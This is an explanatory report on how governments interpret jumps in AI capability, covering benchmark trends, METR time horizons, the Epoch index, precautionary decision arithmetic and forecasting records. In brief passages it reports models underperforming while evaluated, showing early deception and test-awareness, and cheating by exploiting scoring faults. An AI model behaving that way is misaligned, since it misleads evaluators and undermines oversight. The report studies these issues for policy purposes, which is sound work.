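# How governments and analysts interpret successive jumps in AI capability under uncertainty

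## What a jump in AI capability is, and who has to judge it

General-purpose AI systems, such as the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions. Developers release stronger ones every few months. When a new system does something that earlier ones could not, governments have to decide whether to respond, for instance by restricting its release, repairing vulnerable computer networks or writing a law, usually before they know how much the new ability will matter outside a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science for governments, notes that leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which the best systems could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. People who accept the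 same test scores disagree about what they mean for policy.

### Capability, reliability, adoption and effect

A headline such as "AI passes the bar exam" can merge four things. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when people test it well, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Reliability* is how dependably it does the same task on repeated attempts, with the question reworded, or with a broken tool. *Adoption* is what people do with the system, and how often. *Effect* is what the system does to wages, patients or network security.

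GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam candidates. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the score is weak evidence about its usefulness in legal practice. The exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and gives little weight to skills that are hard to test on a computer. They would test a tool's usefulness by giving it to professionals doing realistic work and measuring the difference it makes. They wrote that, as of spring 2025, such "uplift" studies usually found a modest benefit.

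The gap between capability and reliability is partly arithmetic. Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as changing a database, as well as answering questions) completes a task 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure matters to an attacker who can keep trying until something works, while the second matters to a firm that has put the agent in charge of refunds.

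In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), one of general research errands and the other of simulated customer service. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were. Their score for consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the 80% agent scores 0.36. The formula measures consistency regardless of whether the agent is right, so that reliability does not simply rise with capability.

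Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Newer models judged their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but they still gave different results from one run to the next. This evidence is narrow, because the researchers used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single harness (the software around a model that manages its tools and attempts). Another set-up might give different results.

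The speed of adoption is also hard to judge, because analysts could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether it has been fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users worldwide and conclude that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that comparison because computers were expensive and a chatbot account may be free, and because opening an app once is very light use.

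AI can have disappointing effects even after it is adopted. Epic, a US health-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in validation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it relied on diagnoses that doctors would not yet have made when using the tool in practice.

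### What counts as a jump

A *jump* is a result well above what a stated trend line predicted. A *surprise* is a result that startled people only because they hadn't been following the trend as it rose.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An official who had last looked a year before would see the length of task triple. But if that length had been doubling about every seven months, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year, so half an hour is roughly what the trend predicted and there was no jump. Now suppose that a month later another model manages an hour, when the trend predicted 33 minutes. If most earlier models were within a fifth of the trend, this one is a jump, even for a reader who has followed every release.

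Let y be the new result, f(t) the trend's prediction for that date, and s the usual distance of earlier results from the trend line. The size of the jump is (y − f(t))/s, calculated on logarithms when the quantity grows by doubling. The reader's surprise is y minus the last result they remember, so it grows with each month they don't follow the field. Analysts have to fix the line before the result arrives, because anyone who fits it afterwards can adjust it to fit the new result. There is no single agreed answer on which quantity to track or what starting date to use.

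A list of milestones does not show whether any of them came earlier than expected. The list in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) runs from the bar exam in 2023, through silver and then gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found unknown flaws in software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers the list to give readers a feeling for the pace of progress and where it leads. It may well do that, but it contains no predictions for any given date to compare the milestones with.

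### From a developer's claim to a decision

The people who must interpret these results want different things from them. A cyber or intelligence agency needs to know whether a hostile group could now do something it could not do last year. A labour ministry cares more about how many firms have changed the way they work. Legislatures write rules that have to last for years. Government testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, run their own tests. Independent research organisations such as Epoch AI and METR maintain the trend lines, and forecasters put probabilities on what comes next. Most other people hear about a result from the press, often on the day it is announced.

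GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. A developer might announce that its new model beats the experts and therefore has graduate-level scientific reasoning. At that point, only the developer knows what data it trained the model on, how the model did on internal tests and what safety problems came up. It may also have a stronger, unreleased model. Everyone else has only the score and whatever documents the developer chose to publish.

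Outsiders can still check a lot. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief for policymakers, proposes asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. By the brief's ratings, which it acknowledges are subjective, a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claims about specialised science in general need more evidence, and the score largely fails to support a claim of general reasoning.

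Next, a testing institute or a university group tries the model. They can rerun the questions and add new ones, as far as the developer gives them access. They usually cannot inspect the training data, and they cannot build a copy to experiment on because frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Their results can make a model look worse or better than it is. Weak *elicitation* (the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a system can do) understates capability, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed while being evaluated. A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one study they describe, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

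An official then drafts a briefing for the minister. The official may have the institute's findings, perhaps including confidential ones, but the minister will probably read only a page, and test conditions are easy to leave out. Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, worries that record scores lead policymakers to think AI systems are ready for sensitive government work. This concern does not depend on his own evidence, which is slight. In a single trial, he asked one model to judge a British compensation scheme and found its advice politically unrealistic.

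The minister or legislature at the end of the chain decides with the least direct view of the evidence. By then, benchmark results can carry legal weight. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which uses them to help classify models by risk. The developer has often already made the most important decision, which is to release the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

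### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks, and about which remedies work, comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may impose ineffective or harmful measures and may then be stuck with them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to those risks. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers' control over information. Commercial competition and slow institutions make it worse, and would still cause problems if the evidence were good. The group's review had a cut-off of December 2025 and came out in February 2026, by which time some of the systems it covered already had successors.

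People can take evidence seriously and still act before they have proof. In 2025, nobody had shown that new models would help novices make biological weapons, but several developers added safeguards to theirs because their tests could not rule it out. Whether such a step makes sense depends on the burden it imposes and the harm it might prevent.

Suppose taking a precaution means losing 1 unit for certain but prevents a possible loss of 20 units. If p is the probability that the larger loss would otherwise happen, the expected loss from doing nothing is 20p, which is greater than 1 whenever p exceeds 5%. An adviser who puts the probability at 10% expects inaction to lose 2 units, and one who puts it at 40% expects it to lose 8. Both should support the precaution, so the decision doesn't have to wait until they agree on the probability. If their estimates were 2% and 10%, they would disagree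 about whether to act, because the 5% threshold lies between the two.

The example leaves out several complications, and some of them make the difference between 10% and 40% matter again. For instance, the precaution might fail. If it works only a quarter of the time, it saves 5p instead of 20p, the threshold rises to 20%, and the two advisers disagree about whether to take it.

Waiting can have value too. If a free and perfectly accurate test will show in three months whether the danger is real, the government could wait and pay for the precaution only if it is needed. Let q be the chance that a real danger does its damage before the test is finished. Waiting then costs p × (20q + 1 − q) on average, compared with 1 for acting now. Waiting costs less until q reaches about 47% for the adviser at 10%, but only until about 8% for the adviser at 40%. If q is 20%, the first should wait and the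 second should act at once.

Some steps also cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall the copies. If it delays publication, it can still publish later. This is a reason to delay while the facts are unclear, provided the delay is temporary.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole procedure. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of similar ones, and a poker player can calculate odds from a precise model of the game. They argue that AI risk has no such records or model, so the estimates are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. It can also be unclear how much harm a policy would do, or even whether it would make things better or worse, and people weigh restrictions on freedom differently. This is a strong objection where the stakes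 are catastrophic. Vague probabilities are usable if they all lie on one side of the threshold, but the arithmetic is little help when estimates run from 0.1% to 40%, or when the loss might be 2 or 200, which puts the threshold anywhere from 50% down to 0.5%. Rough numbers may be good enough for narrower questions, such as whether criminals will exploit a known type of software flaw this year.

### Whether to watch capability or adoption

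Narayanan and Kapoor's objection belongs to a larger view, that AI is a "normal technology", important in the way that electricity and the internet are. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, after developers invent methods, firms build products, users change their habits and organisations restructure. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not safely gather road experience any faster. When Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, they found mostly decades-old statistical techniques.

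They conclude that policy should concentrate on deployment and on *resilience*, the capacity to absorb shocks, and avoid restricting who may have powerful models. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that their view does not depend on progress stalling, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it.

Some analysts treat capability as early warning because the results have a common source. Clark argues that the achievements on his list come from one underlying technology that developers keep improving, so each is a sign of others to come. Yoshua Bengio said in a Transformer interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the interview mentions early signs of deception and of models recognising that they are being tested. *AI is not normal technology*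 (2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that impacts may well arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not show that AI will go on resembling earlier technologies. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway, because such an unusual technology makes it even more important not to slow down defence.

How soon a jump in capability matters depends largely on who has to adopt the system first. Hospitals and insurers adopt slowly because mistakes have serious consequences for them, and the historical evidence for long delays comes largely from institutions like these. Criminal groups can use a system without validating it first. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and a handful of users would be enough to cause that kind of harm. The claim that risks arrive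 only with deployment also looks weaker for an agent that could reach outside networks while its developer is still testing it. For jobs and economic growth, adoption is surely the better guide, and a benchmark score alone is very weak evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders against misuse can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and that the best protection against a phishing email is a good filter, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. This advice covers how to respond, but defenders still need to learn early that an attack has become possible. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this. They list early-warning systems among the measures worth having whichever view proves right, and they plan to turn their own agent leaderboard into such a system, to identify when AI agents cross capability thresholds that the two regard as necessary, though not always sufficient,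 for large effects. The remaining disagreement is over whether a government should limit who can obtain a model that crosses such a threshold or make it available to as many defenders as possible.

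## How capability trends are measured

Whether a result counts as a jump depends on the trend line it is compared with, and most analysts take theirs from Epoch AI or METR. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both measures are meant to get round *saturation*, which occurs when the best systems all score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them. Many benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, so no single one can show a trend for long.

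### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark can also be too hard to be informative. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better of the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

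score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and testers have obtained these scores:

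| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0, and the middle model's 88% gives it a capability of 2. The middle model scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. Nobody gave the old and new models the same test, but they are now 4 units apart on the same scale, and the formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

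The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If that model had seen some of the hard benchmark's questions in training and scored 27% on it, the hard benchmark would look one unit easier and the new model one unit weaker. Real data contain many such links, so one bad link does less damage. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and kept 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

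The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the published index, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 points on the index. Frontier capability, counting only models that were the best at their release, rose by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points.

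A single score cannot show that a model is good at some things and poor at others. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Anthropic's models with their own general scores and finds the pattern in its title across most generations, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Because models are uneven in this way, their general scores also depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions without adding information. Epoch rates difficulty by how hard a task is for AI systems, so a task that people find trivial can rank as very hard.

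### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that people already understand. Its staff hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, time them on a set of tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. They run the model six times on each task, then fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

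P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which works out at h × e^(−1.39/β).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On such a curve, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 25-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

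A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though readers often think it means that the model works on its own for that long. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything that a person does in two hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, a program can check the results, and the people whom METR times are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. Someone who already knew the code could be much quicker.

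A 50% success rate also combines very different results across tasks. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks close to that length, it succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The ECI and the time horizon mostly agree. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is some evidence that neither measure is mostly noise. It is weaker evidence that either one tracks usefulness at work, because both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers.

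### How the choice of past data changes the forecast

If a time horizon is now H and doubles every d days, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t days. In Time Horizon 1.1, the version of its measurements that it released in January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Anthropic had released that model in November 2025. METR also calculated the doubling time from three different starting dates, and each gives a different forecast for a year after the model's release:

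| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The largest forecast is nearly five times the smallest, although all three start from the same model. The long window goes back to GPT-2 and averages over any changes of pace. The short window picks up a change sooner but includes few models, so one unusual release can change the estimate a lot. Analysts can't tell from the data alone which part of the past the next year will resemble, so they have to judge. An official who reads that "AI doubles every three months" or "every seven months" should first ask what starting date the estimate uses.

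Time-horizon estimates also depend on the set of tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some existing ones. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. On 3 March 2026 METR revised its values again after finding a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The 320-minute figure and the doubling times in the table predate that correction, so they should not be plotted on the same chart as later values.

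On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a suite with much longer tasks and provided a partial check on the three forecasts. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

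For early September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, the forecasts from the three windows were about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the result is closest to the short window's forecast and well above the long window's. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

### Where the measurements break down

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people take on only five of them. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that one or two more successes would significantly raise the horizon of the models it discusses, because only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered for them. Many of those 14 tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning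 exercises, which developers could deliberately train on.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart, so a large jump could go unnoticed inside it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and does not take the 12 hours literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Its longest task takes 30 hours, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

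The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for error in these times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double. The trend could still be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than the others, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

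*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of human task time are equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with human time, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's January figures put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes in early 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in early 2025, so models crossed nearly all of the easier range in those two years. This may explain some of the rapid growth, but it cannot explain all of it, because the rise from 60 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 took nine months and was entirely above that range.

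A model may also cheat by exploiting a fault in the scoring program to pass without doing the task, so METR's reviewers look for such runs and re-score them. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and it did not consider them robust.

Such values can differ widely. Suppose that in every six runs on 20-hour tasks, a model passes two honestly, passes two by cheating and fails two. Its success rate is 33% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs, and 67% if they count cheating as success. With a β of 0.86, the corresponding horizons are 9, 20 and 45 hours. The lowest figure is probably the best guide to what the model will do for an employer. A security agency may also want to know how often the model found the flaw that let it cheat.

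The harness, the software that runs a model through a test, can affect the result as much as the model does. When METR moved the same tasks from its own harness to one built by UK AISI, its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were small relative to the confidence intervals. The difference was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context as it works.

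Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came out on the same day, so the 37-point gap between them is not a trend. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since those models were tested with the same standard harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of Astra's capability, because the model had a better harness. An analyst who compared the 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness would be measuring the difference between harnesses as well as the difference between models.

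A faulty benchmark can hide real progress or create the appearance of it. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that fixed all 500 correctly might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the expected answers could outscore a more capable one.

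Errors in a benchmark carry over into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because its formula allows scores to approach 100%. If errors limit scores to 84% and the benchmark's slope is 1, the formula places even a perfect programmer only about 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Other benchmarks in the index can correct this if they have fewer or different errors.

New benchmarks give the best models room to improve for a while. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced one that covers 11 fields, including chip design and law. The best model scored 12%. A low score does not always mean low capability, because safety filters can interfere with a test. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra third, but that Astra moves into first place if the ranking leaves out three fields where this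 happened. Every model scored zero in law, so that field does not show which models are better, just as it would not if they had all scored 100%.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress by fitting two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models and estimating from the data where the lines meet. The break came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. This was just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for declaring an acceleration.

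Ho and colleagues also ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If an analyst initially puts the chance of a real acceleration at 50% and assumes the method would always catch one, an alarm should raise that estimate to about 72%. That is enough to justify looking further, which is what they suggest doing after an alarm.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as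 fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence that progress has sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

These three results are not fully independent, since the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. Epoch's remaining measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may train for different conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in the data.

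Epoch cautions that all three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers use such checks in *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and they were using much more of it when progress accelerated. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claiming that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and he argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. The ECI's units are equal only if the logistic formula is right, and METR's only if each doubling of task length is an equal step, which Fithian's results contradict for short tasks. The objection seems right about "twice as fast"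 as a statement about capability in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a straight line through the earlier data would have predicted scores that were too low.

By November 2026 there was evidence of a further acceleration, at least at Anthropic, whose internal data METR spent 11 weeks examining. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main measurement, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate of 1.7 left out newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025, the basis for comparison,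 may have been unusually slow.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the assessment, and governments that want to use it have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

One company can also speed up without the frontier doing the same. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI used an internal version of Epoch's index to estimate that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's estimate is 17% higher, not double. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of the acceleration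 in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with competitors. This would explain why Anthropic sped up more than the frontier, but it may not apply to unreleased models, which are missing from public charts.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's November 2026 update tried to measure some of what the older tests left out. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, Faisal writes that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

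Another way to measure capability is to track how often agents complete real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finished research tasks assigned by the company's staff. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Staff may also have changed what they delegated as the agents improved, so the same success rate in March and October would not necessarily reflect the same ability.

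Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used data like these to estimate that the 80% horizon on real research tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR's horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long. He expected some gap because METR times people who are new to a project, but thought this would explain a factor of ten at most. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and he reports that the uncertainty in it does not change his conclusions much.

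OpenAI's percentages suggest that the gap depends on how reliable the agent has to be. If each group of tasks is placed at its middle length, a METR-style curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October figures give a little over two hours and about 16 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon was doubling every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. Each curve is based on only two points and extends to tasks much shorter than the ones behind the percentages, so the estimates could be well off, especially at 80%.

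If the pattern holds, METR's chart at the 50% success rate is a reasonable guide to the risk from attackers, who can keep retrying. The figures for 80% success on real work are a better guide for a ministry trying to judge when firms will hand over whole jobs, but so far they come from only a couple of companies and cover less than a year.

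## How capability is forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

The trend lines from Epoch AI and METR describe the past, but governments also need to anticipate the next few years. Analysts can extend a trend, ask AI researchers when they expect particular milestones, run tournaments and panels and later score the predictions, or write scenarios without probabilities. Most forecasters who gave numbers expected AI to improve more slowly on tests than it did. Predicted dates for human-level AI are much harder to check, and many of them depend on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

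### Trends and surveys

Forecasters who extend trends in AI capability assume that computing power, which largely produced those trends, will keep growing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. It cites an estimate that growth could continue at this pace until about 2030, when a single training run might use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all US data centres at the time of the estimate. After that, power is likely to run short first, followed closely by chips and data. Extending the trend to 2035 therefore requires assuming that developers will find a way round these limits, which a forecast for 2028 can ignore.

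Surveys rely on AI researchers knowing where their field is heading. The best known is the AI Impacts survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues checked and revised, discusses its results. In 2023 the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A later round brought the date forward to 2042.

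The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labor", and the median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is odd, because such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but 69 years is a long time for firms to keep paying people for work that machines do better. Sarma and colleagues also report that different wordings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The move from 2047 to 2042 is smaller than that, so it shows a change of opinion only if the wording and the mix of respondents stayed the same.

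### Tournaments and panels

Tournaments ask for probabilities on questions that will have a definite answer, so their organisers can find out who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

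| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as four misses or one. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to 1 in 500, a 65-fold difference. If a single cause decided all four, the difference would be only about 2.5-fold. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because all four results came from the same improvement in language models.

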